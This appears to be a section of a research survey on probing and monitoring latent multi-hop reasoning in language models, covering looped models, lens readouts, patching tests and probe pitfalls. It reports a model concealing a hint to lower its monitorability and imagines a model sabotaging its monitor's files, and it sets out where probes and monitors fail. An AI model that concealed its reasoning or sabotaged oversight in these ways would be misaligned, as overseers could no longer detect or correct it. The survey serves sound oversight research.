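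The model can also use the later thoughts. In another test, the researchers blocked the answer marker from attending to the markers and to all but one of the thoughts, and any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The model probably holds several copies of the bridge. Correcting an early copy also corrects the ones computed from it, but correcting the fourth leaves the earlier copies wrong.

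In three-hop problems, both bridges were readable. With four or more hops, probes and the lens found only the last one or two bridges, even with 31 hops. Varying the number of thought vectors between 1 and 20 didn't reliably produce a longer chain.

A model can often predict the answer here from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest, because most steps erase part of the history. For example, if the next input is 10, running values of 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, because the products 30, 80 and 130 leave the same remainder when divided by 50. In general, multiplying by x modulo m merges gcd(x, m) different values into one, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. About 59% of the possible inputs share a factor with 50 and so cause this merging.

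With a prime modulus such as 41, no step erases information, so the model would have to track every value. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last bridge was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task built from random lookup tables, where they could choose how many steps lost information. When early steps are missing from a model like this, the model may never have computed them separately. These were very small models on synthetic tasks, so the pattern may not carry over to larger ones.

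### Reading a looped model at each loop

If a looped model, such as GPT-6 Astra is reported to be, applies a stack M of L layers T times to each token, then

output = head( M( … M( embedding ) … ) ), with effective depth L × T.

The looped model Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). Other models, such as Huginn, loop only a few middle layers. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor through their written reasoning than ordinary models of similar size or depth. But when they told a smaller Ouro model to conceal a hint it had received, increasing its loops from four to eight cut its monitorability score on logic questions from 78% to 42%.

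The location of a probe on a looped model is specified by loop number as well as position and layer. The end of each loop is a convenient site. In many looped models, the output layer reads from this same point after the final loop, so it is better suited to reading these states than the middle layers of an ordinary model.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) read eight models this way. In six of them, the top-ranked word after the first loop already matched the final one for 76% to 89% of generated tokens. Huginn reached 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. But many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, and an early guess at the next word doesn't show when the model takes an intermediate step.

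That requires tasks with known steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small models a shuffled list of links between 16 nodes and asked where a given number of hops would lead. They trained probes on the position just before the answer. In a model with four layers looped eight times, the nodes of an eight-hop path became readable one after another, roughly one per loop. A model with eight layers looped four times fitted several hops into a loop, so loop numbers don't correspond to step numbers in any fixed way. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had learned the task, no hops of a four-hop path were readable until layer 26, but all of them were by layer 30.

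Probes also detected steps that the output layer missed. The output layer tracked every hop in only one training run per loop budget, while the probes tracked every hop on four-hop paths in most runs. But a probe could still detect a node for about two loops after the model had moved past it, so a hit doesn't show that the model is working on that node now.

The right position depends on the prompt. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied chains of facts that a model had memorised, using prompts that gave an entity followed by a series of relations. Each bridge, or intermediate entity, was readable at the relation that produces it. In "Toronto, country, capital", for example, Canada would be readable at "country". At one such token, they replaced only the part of the state that encoded the bridge. When they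 did this in loops 2 to 5 on ten-hop chains, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. When the inserted state came from a different route to the same entity, the model kept its original answer more than 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model uses the bridge at that token.

The right loop to probe depends on how the model was trained. Massoli and colleagues studied eight-loop models that had memorised invented biographies. They found that facts were almost fully readable after 3.9 loops in models that had learned 20,000 biographies, and after 6.7 loops in models that had learned 100,000. When training scored the output of every loop and each loop had its own readout, facts were readable after the first loop.

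A probe trained on one loop can often be used on others. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes on a version of Ouro to pick the best of several candidate answers. At layer 8, accuracy was 40% on the first loop (chance was 28%), 56% on the second and 63% on the third. A probe trained on the last loop worked nearly as well on the first loop as one trained on the first, but probes trained on the first loop lost 11 to 21 points on the last. These probes predicted answer quality, so the results may not hold for probes that detect an intermediate value.

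The Jacobian lens needs more care in choosing which output to fit it to. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that a lens fitted to Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops, because the effects it measures fade at the boundaries between loops. Lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful words from the second loop onwards.

### Where to place the probes

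For filler tokens, the search should cover the upper half of the layers at every position from the last word of the question to the answer position, including any label in between. Combining scores across positions is better than relying on a single dot, because the best site can move. When Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 at higher numerical precision, the best site for the second number moved by four positions. If a model writes dots or counts in its own output, those tokens should be probed the same way.

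For a model that reasons in vectors, probes should cover the beginning marker, every thought position and the marker before the answer. The early thoughts are the best place to test whether the model uses a value. On long chains, the last bridge is the most likely to be readable. The vectors don't appear in the transcript, so one pass over the finished text can't recover them. The researcher has to save them as the model runs or run the thought steps again.

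Word order can help choose which token positions to probe in a looped model, as in an ordinary one, but the probe should read every loop. Reading only the last loop could miss earlier bridges, which became less readable as later ones formed in one of the models that Massoli and colleagues tested. A practical start is to read two points in each loop, a middle layer and the end, with the probe trained on a late loop and checked on the earlier ones. For Ouro-2.6B, this means reading 8 hidden states per token instead of 192.

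## When no intermediate step can be found

A search of the hidden states sometimes finds the answer but no step leading to it. For example, Llama 3 3B can correctly give the birth year of a film's director although the logit lens shows no sign of the director's name. This result doesn't show whether the model went straight from the film to the year, represented the director in a form the lens can't read, or represented the director at a site nobody checked.

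### Similar tasks, with and without a visible step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) built 18 two-step tasks of the form g(f(x)) for *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* In one, f maps a word to its antonym and g translates the antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, f maps a film to its director and g maps the director to a birth year, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then 1942. Each prompt gave ten inputs with their final outputs, followed by a new input. The prompts didn't name either function, because wording such as "the birth year of the director of" might have pushed the model towards working in two steps.

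The researchers analysed only examples where the model got both the separate steps and the full task right, which left 12 tasks with enough data. They applied the logit lens at every layer, from the tokens of the input to the last token before the answer, and scored each example by the best rank that the intermediate value z reached:

score = max over i, l of 1 / rank(z at h(i, l))

A score of 1 means z ranked first somewhere, and 0.1 means its best rank was tenth. If the two functions could also run in the opposite order, the intermediate value from that order counted too.

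In the antonym task, the English antonym rose clearly before the Spanish word did, but in the film task the director never appeared. Whether a step was visible could differ even between nearly identical tasks, such as adding 10 then doubling and adding 100 then doubling. Across all tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate value was usually either in the top two or outside the top ten. The figure was 77% to 85% in four other models.

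Across tasks, the visibility of an intermediate step accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how well the model did (r² = 0.22). An overseer therefore can't assume that a model takes two readable steps just because it reliably gets a two-step question right.

### Tasks that amount to a single shift

The best predictor of a missing step was the geometry of the task. Every token has an input embedding e and an output vector u, which the output layer compares with the final state. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one vector t that leads from any input to its answer:

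u(g(f(x))) ≈ e(x) + t

Older word-embedding models represent some relations as a roughly constant shift, such as the one from each country to its capital. The researchers fitted a shift t on 100 examples and measured how closely it predicted the answers to the rest. Tasks that a single shift fitted better showed weaker signs of an intermediate value, with an r² of 0.65 across tasks and 0.61 to 0.75 in the four other models. This makes sense because each layer adds vectors to the state. If adding t leads from film to year, the model can reach the year without representing the director.

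However, the correlation rests on about a dozen tasks, and the fit also depends on how close together a task's answers lie. If they are all close together, almost any shift towards that region will fit well. Birth years are an extreme case because the study used only the first token of each answer. Llama 3 splits a year such as 1942 into "194" and "2", so the first token gives only the decade, which a model might guess from the period of the film.

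This also leaves a gap in the search for the director. The model had to get the whole year right, but it predicts the last digit at the token "194", which comes after the positions the study read. It may have identified the director there instead of mapping the film directly to the answer. This explanation fits less well for some examples in other tasks that also lacked a visible step, such as finding the headquarters of the company behind a product.

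The researchers checked their results with a version of Patchscopes. They inserted each state into a prompt that repeats random tokens in pairs, so that the model would repeat whatever the state contained. Intermediate steps were visible in broadly the same tasks, but the correlation with geometry fell to an r² of 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens is better suited to these intermediate values. Even so, the strength of the main result depends on the readout method.

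They also tested whether the visible values affected the answer. They took a state from a run where the model had to translate one word's antonym into German, and inserted it into a run where the model had to translate another word's antonym into Spanish. If the state carries the antonym, the model should move towards the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym, which is the answer to neither prompt. The score for this translation rose by 0.20 on average, while the score for the second run's original answer fell by 0.95. The score for the German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the state carried more than the antonym.

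The insertion had less effect on examples without a visible step, which supports the idea that the model handles them differently. But the inserted states all came from runs where the lens could read an intermediate value, so the test would miss a value stored in another form. The test also needs two tasks with the same first function, so it could not be run on the only task that started by finding a film's director.

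### Memorised answers

A model can also skip the intermediate step because it has seen the subject and the answer together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such questions. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also gave each model versions of the questions with the subject removed, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the birth year of an unnamed person. If the model still answered correctly, they dropped the question for that model, because it could have been guessing a common answer.

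Scores were about three times as high on a comparable set of questions without these controls. In an older dataset about celebrities, 85% of the questions had a subject and answer that appeared together in a single public corpus.

On the filtered questions, success depended on the type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5% of the questions whose component facts it knew, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.6%. When the bridge was a year, they answered 5.7% and 6.7%. The country figures rest on at most 166 questions, compared with nearly 7,000 for years. The year figures no longer show the limit of what models can do, since Gemini 3 Pro later answered 60% of the two-hop questions in Ryan Greenblatt's test, where every bridge is a number. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also found the bridge more often for countries than for years, so the intermediate step was easier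 to read for the kind of question that models handled better.

This seems to conflict with the weak link between visible intermediate steps and accuracy in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks. One reason may be that they didn't filter out memorised answers, which let a model do well without an intermediate step. However, filtering removes only memorised pairs. A single shift can still give the right answer when the subject and answer never appeared together, so passing a shortcut-free test doesn't prove that the model formed the intermediate step.

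In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the difference between shortcuts and reasoning. They classed a question as a shortcut if the model could answer it with part of the prompt masked, and as reasoning if the question passed the shortcut filters and the model named the right bridge when it wrote out its steps. They then used the logit lens to read the last token of the subject, such as "Machu Picchu". They measured what share of the top 1,000 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about Peru, rather than looking only for "Peru". They call this share the attribute rate (AR).

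In LLaMA 2 7B, the attribute rate for the bridge was 58% on reasoning questions and 5% on shortcuts. For the answer, it was similar in both groups, at 38% and 35%. This led to a simple test:

ARR = log( AR(bridge) / AR(answer) )

A value above zero indicates reasoning. The test agreed with the researchers' labels about 90% of the time, but LLaMA 2 7B had far more shortcut questions (1,878) than reasoning questions (328). With the reported accuracies, the test would label about 470 questions as reasoning and be wrong about 39% of them. The test also reads only the subject, so it would miss a bridge that forms at the final token.

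The researchers then fine-tuned the model on text in which subjects and answers appeared together. On the reasoning questions, the attribute rate for the bridge fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate for the answer hardly changed. A probe that finds an intermediate step may therefore stop finding it after further training, even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

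Invented facts offer the strictest control against memorised answers. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, to teach the models to combine facts. On another 243 pairs, the models knew both facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't write it out, they were no better than chance at answering two-hop questions, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

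The researchers tried to train the missing step into Llama 3 8B directly, by rewarding the model when the logit lens showed the bridge at layer 10, at the last token of the phrase describing it. The model learned this perfectly for the training questions, but the bridge didn't become readable in new ones, and accuracy stayed at chance. A probe tested only on the training questions would have found the intermediate step every time, even though the model couldn't do the task.

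The models did better when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because training then links Russ directly to Showing. The most informative case combined an invented fact with a real one. In one example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing any steps, although it knew only about 65% of the real facts. Nothing in its training linked the invented person to the language's creator, so it must have combined the two facts.

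How a model learned a fact may affect whether it can combine that fact with others. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas the model must take Hay as an input to recall the next fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a similar idea by fine-tuning models on changed facts about real entities. For example, a model might learn that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, then have to name her country's head of state. Qwen2.5 7B answered 30% of such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 54% for the same chains with their original facts.

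To see how the model represents Japan when it reads about it, Shi took the state e at the last token of "This is about Japan" in the original model, and compared it with the state h at the phrase describing the bridge, such as "the country she is a citizen of":

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

At layer 24 of 28, the median distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after it. The model could output the new fact, but in the two-hop question its state had moved no closer to Japan. When Shi replaced h with e at an earlier layer, accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 54%. So the second hop still worked, but the model was giving it the wrong input.

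A probe for Japan at that phrase would usually, and correctly, find nothing, even though the model answers "Japan" when asked for the woman's citizenship. Shi's explanation covers bridges that the model knows from pretraining, but it doesn't settle why models fail when both facts are invented. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure in which the bridge was one of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, the models could separately name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but in most settings they rarely combined the two facts to give the birthday of the person's friend.

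### Steps that the readout misses

In other cases, the model does form the step but the readout can't detect it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, with prompts that gave an entity and then two relations. In their main experiment, the logit lens could read the bridge at the first relation in 92% of cases before the model could answer new two-hop questions, and in 99% once it could answer them. Knowing whether the bridge was readable therefore barely helped predict whether the model could reason with it.

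The arrangement of the states was more informative. For each bridge b, the researchers collected the states h from all the questions that pass through b, averaged them to get a centre c_b, and measured how tightly they clustered:

cohesion(b) = average of cos(h, c_b)

Before the model could reason, its hidden states for the same bridge entity were scattered. As its accuracy on new questions rose, these states clustered, even when the model reached the entity by different routes. The clusters can't simply reflect shared answers, because the model hadn't yet seen the second relation at the position where the states were read.

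In a further experiment, the lens would have failed. The researchers removed the single facts behind the two-hop questions from the training data, so the model no longer had to name those bridges as outputs. Early in training, it could still name many of them when asked, so its internal states for them were in a form the output layer could read. It then lost this ability while its two-hop accuracy kept rising, because it had moved to a form that it could use for reasoning but that the output layer could not read.

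Clusters aren't proof of reasoning either. In a larger model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, they formed well before accuracy on new questions improved, presumably because the model still had to learn the second hop. Ye and colleagues conclude that clusters are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of reasoning. Their evidence comes from models trained on symbols, and a model trained on ordinary text is more likely to keep its states close to words.

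Large models can also use a value that never appears in the Jacobian lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model short passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue a passage, the model had to track how many characters were in the current line. It broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. Swapping the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties, as in the bridge swaps described earlier, didn't move the break.

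When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the model answered 46. Making the same exchange now changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the exchange changed the answer from F to S. They found the same pattern across 11 passages. The model had the count in every case, but put it into a word-like form only when it had to report the count or use it in an unfamiliar way.

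In a related test with Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was continuing a passage or answering a question about its language. Replacing this value with "French" changed the answer to "French", and changed a requested author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the value read by the lens had no effect on the continuation.

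Gurnee and colleagues tested how much a model can do without the directions the lens reads. At each position, they removed the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, two-hop accuracy fell to almost zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. The researchers say they can't predict whether a task will depend on these directions. For practised or routine tasks, finding nothing with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't tracking something.

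### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher changes one part of the search:

| Change to the search | Direct mapping | Form that the readout misses | Site not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same readout, more positions and layers | Still nothing | Still nothing | The step appears |
| Other readouts at the original sites | No gain over the input | The step appears | No gain over the input |
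| New subjects, linked to the bridge by an invented fact | Answers should be poor | Answers can be correct | Answers can be correct |

It makes sense to first check that the readout can find the bridge in this model at all. The mixed questions from Balesni and colleagues suit this check. If all a model has learned about an invented person is that they live in Toronto, and it correctly names the capital of their country, it must have combined facts. If the readout finds Canada in few of these correct answers, finding nothing elsewhere is weak evidence that the bridge is absent. The test may need many questions, because models often fail them for the reasons Shi describes.

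Next, the researcher should widen the search to every position from the last word needed for the step up to the final token, at all layers. In the small model from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, for example, the bridge was readable one token before the end. If the answer has several tokens, the search should cover them too, since the model may need the bridge only for a later part.

If the wider search still finds nothing, the next step is to try a different readout. A linear probe can find values with no word-like form, but it must beat a baseline that uses only the input. Two other methods need no training: checking whether questions with the same bridge produce similar states, and Shi's comparison with the state the model forms when it reads the bridge's name. If the value appears in the lens only when the model is asked for it, as the character count did, the model has the information,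 and the lens is the wrong tool for the original task.

The questions must separate the bridge from the answer. In the film task, *Cape Fear* and *Taxi Driver* share a director, Martin Scorsese, who was born in 1942. *Fitzcarraldo* is by Werner Herzog, who was born the same year. If the states for the two Scorsese films are much closer to each other than to the state for *Fitzcarraldo*, and the gap is larger than in the input embeddings, the model probably represents the director. If all three are equally close, the similarity may come from the year. The test would need many such groups, because two Scorsese films also share a country and a style.

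Direct mapping is the best explanation only when these searches fail and there is also positive evidence for it. Such evidence includes a single shift that predicts the answers for new inputs, the subject and answer appearing together in training text, and the model still answering when the prompt leaves out the first relation. Poor results with new subjects are consistent with direct mapping, but they may only mean that fine-tuning stored the new fact in an unusable form. Good results with new subjects don't rule out direct mapping for familiar ones, since a model can combine facts about an invented person and still map Toronto directly to Ottawa.

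Failed searches, however many, don't prove that the step is absent, because trained probes can miss even a digit known to be present. A careful report of a negative result therefore lists the sites and readouts searched, and gives the share of control questions on which the same search found a known bridge. Finding the bridge in 95% of the controls and 2% of the questions under study is good evidence of a real difference, but the negative result means little if the search found the bridge in only 30% of the controls.

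### Monitoring a model that maps directly

If a model has no separate intermediate step, a probe can still detect its conclusion. When the answer is one word, a probe in the upper layers at the final token gives almost no warning, because the word follows immediately. Probes are more useful when the model settles on an action and then takes many tokens to carry it out. For example, a probe might detect that the model is about to disable a check before the model has written the command.

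An overseer can also vary the input. Suppose a model is asked to edit a file that belongs to the system monitoring it. The overseer can run the task many times with that file and many times with an otherwise identical file from an unrelated system. If the model makes damaging edits mainly to the monitoring system's file, then ownership affects its edits, whether or not any hidden state represents ownership separately. This comparison works even on closed models, because it requires only their outputs.

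How far such tests generalise depends on the kind of mapping. If one shift covers a whole class of inputs, results on a sample from that class should hold reasonably well for the rest. But if the model has memorised separate pairs, good behaviour on a thousand inputs may be weak evidence about the next one.

A monitor can't identify the model's reason from a single case. The model might damage the file because it belongs to the monitor or because its name resembles those of files the model learned to delete. Both reasons can produce the same conclusion at the final token, and only further variations of the input can distinguish them. An overseer also has no intermediate value to detect early or change to prevent the action.

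Training may make this more common. Gurnee and colleagues warn that if training reinforces a harmful behaviour enough, the behaviour could become as automatic as breaking a line at the right width, and the lens might show nothing while the model carries it out.

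## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can miss a value that is certainly in a hidden state, and can find one that has no effect on the answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows both failures in open models and develops a series of tests for whether a model has computed a value and uses it.

Researchers have worried for years that a probe may read information the model doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and found that a small neural network, used as a probe, predicted these labels with 92.8% accuracy, nearly as well as it predicted parts of speech (97.3%). Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses information by removing it. A linear probe on the early language model BERT could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy,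 but deleting that information left BERT's word predictions as accurate as before. Random-label controls are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns the labels by position, because a probe can score well just by recognising where in a chain of thought a hidden state comes from.

### A digit that an ordinary probe misses

Merin starts with the simplest value a model could hold, a digit copied from the question. The prompts were school maths problems ending in "Answer:", and the probe used the hidden state at the final token to predict the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. An ordinary linear probe scored between 12% and 27% on kinds of problem it hadn't been trained on, across two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of the looped model Ouro.

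To check whether the digit was there at all, Merin used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Each question came in ten copies, one for each value v of the digit. Subtracting the average of the ten states removes everything the copies share:

h̃(v) = h(v) − (1/10) Σ_u h(u)

The copies differ only in the digit, so any difference that remains must come from it. A probe trained on these differences read the digit with an average accuracy of 79%, 85% and 88% in three of the models, and 92% to 97% across the states of the fourth, Ouro-1.4B.

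The ordinary probe fails because the digit changes the state only slightly. In Ouro-1.4B, the states for the ten copies of a question varied only 5% to 7% as much as the states for different questions. More training data helped, but even with about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached just 52%, and only in the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, an ordinary probe on Ouro read both numbers almost perfectly. So a probe that works well on uniform test prompts may fail on varied text even though the state still contains the value.

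Minimal pairs can show that a value is present, but they can't replace a monitor's probe because they require other versions of the same prompt. Using just one other version recovers much of the signal, with accuracies of 65% to 90%.

A probe can also succeed by reading information that the model may not use. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches and varied either the number or the colour. At the final token in Ouro-1.4B, minimal pairs identified the number at least 96% of the time and the colour at least 99% of the time, but changing the number hardly ever changed the first token of the model's answer. Every token that Merin varied was detectable at the final token. A probe that finds the sum of two numbers there may therefore be computing it from copies of the numbers, and the model may never have added them.

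### Copies, mixtures and computed values

Suppose the question contains two digits, x and y, and a probe recovers their sum. If the state holds only separate copies of the digits, it has the form

h = f(x) + g(y).

A linear probe can still beat chance on a state that holds only copies of the digits, for instance because large digits make large sums more likely. Merin measures the highest accuracy such a probe can reach, called the copy ceiling, by training the same kind of probe on the digits themselves, with a separate yes-or-no input for each possible value. Any function of one digit is linear in these inputs, so a probe on a state that holds only copies can't exceed the ceiling. If a probe on the model's real state does exceed it, the model has combined the digits in some way.

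The target is usually the sum's remainder after division by 5 rather than its last digit, because x + y and x − y are always both odd or both even. A probe that detects only whether they are odd or even could therefore predict the last digit of either better than chance.

A probe that beats the ceiling is reading more than copies of the inputs, but it may only be reading a mixture of them. A network can mix its inputs in a way that lets a probe read many combinations, including ones the network doesn't need. When Ouro-1.4B had to add two numbers, probes on the state before its answer beat the ceiling by 37 percentage points for x + y and by 46 points for x − y, although the task only required the sum.

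Merin therefore swaps the operation. Each problem has a twin that differs only in one phrase, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". A computed value should be the sum in the first version and the difference in the second. Let V(x + y) be the share of the variation between states that the value of x + y explains, once the copies have been subtracted out. Then

D₊ = V(x + y) − V(x − y), on addition problems

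D₋ = V(x − y) − V(x + y), on subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the states are biased toward differences by a fixed amount on every question, that bias lowers D₊ and raises D₋ equally, so I doesn't change. To pass, a value must have D₊ and D₋ both above zero and I at least 0.30 times N, the average share that the needed value explains.

Merin derived the figure of 0.30 from synthetic data. Merin built 420 sets of artificial states that held copies of the inputs and a random mixture of them, but no computed value. The highest ratio of I to N among these sets was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to 0.30. None of 420 new sets passed.

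An earlier version of the swap compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variation. It failed a check at a position where the answer was known. Just before Qwen2.5 7B wrote a sum, its state held so much information about the two digits that probes could read even random functions of them with 99% to 100% accuracy, so a probe for the sum could not score noticeably higher.

These tests show at most that a computed value is present. To find out whether the model uses it, Merin replaces only the part of the state that encodes the value with the corresponding part from a partner prompt:

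h′ = h + UUᵀ(h_partner − h)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that separate the possible values. Merin computes them from the average state for each value, after removing any overlap with the directions that encode copied inputs. The value counts as used if the output changes to match the partner's value at least 10 percentage points more often than when the replacement covers random directions. The other control replaces the whole state. If even that leaves the output unchanged, the output doesn't depend on the site, so a narrower replacement has no effect to detect.

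In one arithmetic task, replacing the sum's directions changed the sum that the model wrote in 30% of pairs when the copy was left in, but in 2% when it was removed. Most of the apparent effect came from a copied digit that the model still needed.

A test that never detects anything would also produce low numbers, so Merin tried the replacement where the model certainly uses the value. Replacing the sum's directions one token before Qwen2.5 7B wrote the sum made it write the partner's sum in 61% of pairs. The model needed the written sum again four tokens later, and making the replacement at the written sum changed the later result in 81% of pairs. The method also worked in five small transformers trained from scratch to use a value that they never wrote, eight tokens before the answer. In those models, the operation swap gave a positive result at every position where a probe could read the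 value, including positions where nothing used it, so a positive result is evidence only that the value is present.

### The country at two positions

The clearest demonstration reuses the earlier example sentence about bridge positions, "The capital of the country where the city of Toronto is located is". Merin gave Qwen2.5 7B versions of this sentence for 1,038 cities in 25 countries, after three worked examples. The model knew every city's country and could name the capital, but it never wrote the country.

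The table compares the last token of the city's name with the final token, "is". The model has 28 layers. The replacement rows give the share of prompts in which the answer changed to the capital of the other city's country.

| Measurement | City's last token | Final token |
|---|---|---|
| Country readable after layer 4 | 54% | 25% |
| Country readable from layer 12 | 94–96% | 92–100% |
| Whole state replaced after one of layers 4 to 12 | 82–84% | 0–5% |
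| Whole state replaced after layer 20 | 58% | 0–5% |
| Whole state replaced after layer 24 | 0% | 100% |
| Country's directions replaced after layers 8, 12 and 16 | 79% | 0% |

Up to layer 20, replacing the entire state at the final token, "is", almost never changes the answer, even though probes there read the country with up to 100% accuracy at middle layers. The model must take what it needs from an earlier token somewhere between layers 20 and 24. The city's token is the site that matters, as in several of the pretrained models described earlier, but anyone choosing by probe accuracy might well choose the final token at a middle layer instead.

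A whole state carries the city's identity as well as the country, and the narrow replacement separates the two. Replacing only the country's directions, which span 24 dimensions, changed the answer in 79% of pairs, close to the 85% for replacing the whole state at the same layers. Replacing the directions that encode the city's name changed the answer in no pairs.

The experiment establishes where the information that decides the answer sits, but not whether the model has already taken the second hop by then. Each country has one capital, so the 25 averages that define the country's directions would look the same if the model had already stored "Ottawa" instead of "Canada" at the city's token, which this word order allows. As with the two film directors born in the same year, a test needs bridges that share an answer, such as Germany and Austria for a question about official languages.

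When choosing where to place probes, it is practical to patch first. In the Toronto sentence, the country can appear only at the last four positions. Testing those at every fourth layer takes 28 patched runs per pair of cities, which is little work for such a short prompt. The researcher then trains probes where patching changes the answer, and uses the narrower replacement to check that the change comes from the value the probe reads and not from something else in the state.

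An unused copy is still useful for detection, since a probe at the final token can read it to tell that the model has worked out the country. But the probe can't support the claim that the country led to the answer, and editing the copy won't change what the model does. The model might also use the copy if the original were damaged, and replacing one site at a time wouldn't reveal this.

### Choosing which directions to replace

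A narrow replacement can also fail because it replaces the wrong directions. It is tempting to use the probe's own weights, since the probe has already found the value. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why this can go wrong for probes that predict a number, such as a birth year. If we describe the states by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight that the probe gives each one is

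w = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Here cov is the covariance between the target and the state's coordinate along that direction, σ² is the variance of that coordinate, n is the number of training examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Many researchers leave out the penalty (λ = 0), and dividing by a tiny variance can then turn a chance correlation into a large weight.

For example, a model might use one direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and ignore another with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.0001. Without the penalty, the probe's weights are 0.25 and 1, so the ignored direction gets the larger weight. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.0001. A real state has thousands of directions, and many of them may be like the ignored one.

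Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with the prompt "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They replaced the state's component along a probe's direction with the component from a person born in another decade, then measured the average squared gap, in decades, between the model's prediction and the second person's decade. This was 13.7 with no replacement. The probe without a penalty predicted birth years best on the data it was fitted to, but replacing the component along its direction left the average at 13.7. Using the best penalised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1, and using a direction trained specifically to change the output reduced it to 6.4. So the model uses a direction for birth year that the unpenalised probe missed.

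Checking accuracy on held-out data would have exposed the faulty probe in Llama, but not in a toy transformer they also tested. In the toy transformer, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the penalised one on held-out data, but it had almost no effect on the output. They recommend choosing the penalty by the replacement's effect on the output. The theory covers probes that predict numbers, and it is not yet known whether it extends to the classifiers that most probing studies use.

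Some negative results are hard to interpret. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a recurrent model that solves Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Linear probes could read many features of the puzzle, but removing the directions they found had about as little effect as removing random ones. Replacing whole states had a much larger effect. The readable features may be by-products, or the probes may have found the wrong directions for features that the model does use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests one way to narrow the search for features the model uses. It ranked features separately by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Many of the probe's features had little effect on behaviour, but some features on both lists consistently affected both the probe and the behaviour.

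### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". A model must find B = 5 to reach the answer, A = 6. If it works out both values before it starts writing, the chain of thought might be an explanation made up afterwards, but if it works them out as it writes, a monitor that reads the chain sees the actual computation.

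Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every position and layer, and treated a value as derived once accuracy passed 90%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best probe accuracy before the chain of thought was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. Inside the chain, both passed 97%. They also replaced blocks of hidden states with those from another problem. Replacing states in the chain often changed the final answer, but replacing them in the problem statement had little effect. They conclude that models compute sub-answers while writing the chain, and that the chain therefore faithfully reflects the computation, at least for tasks like these.

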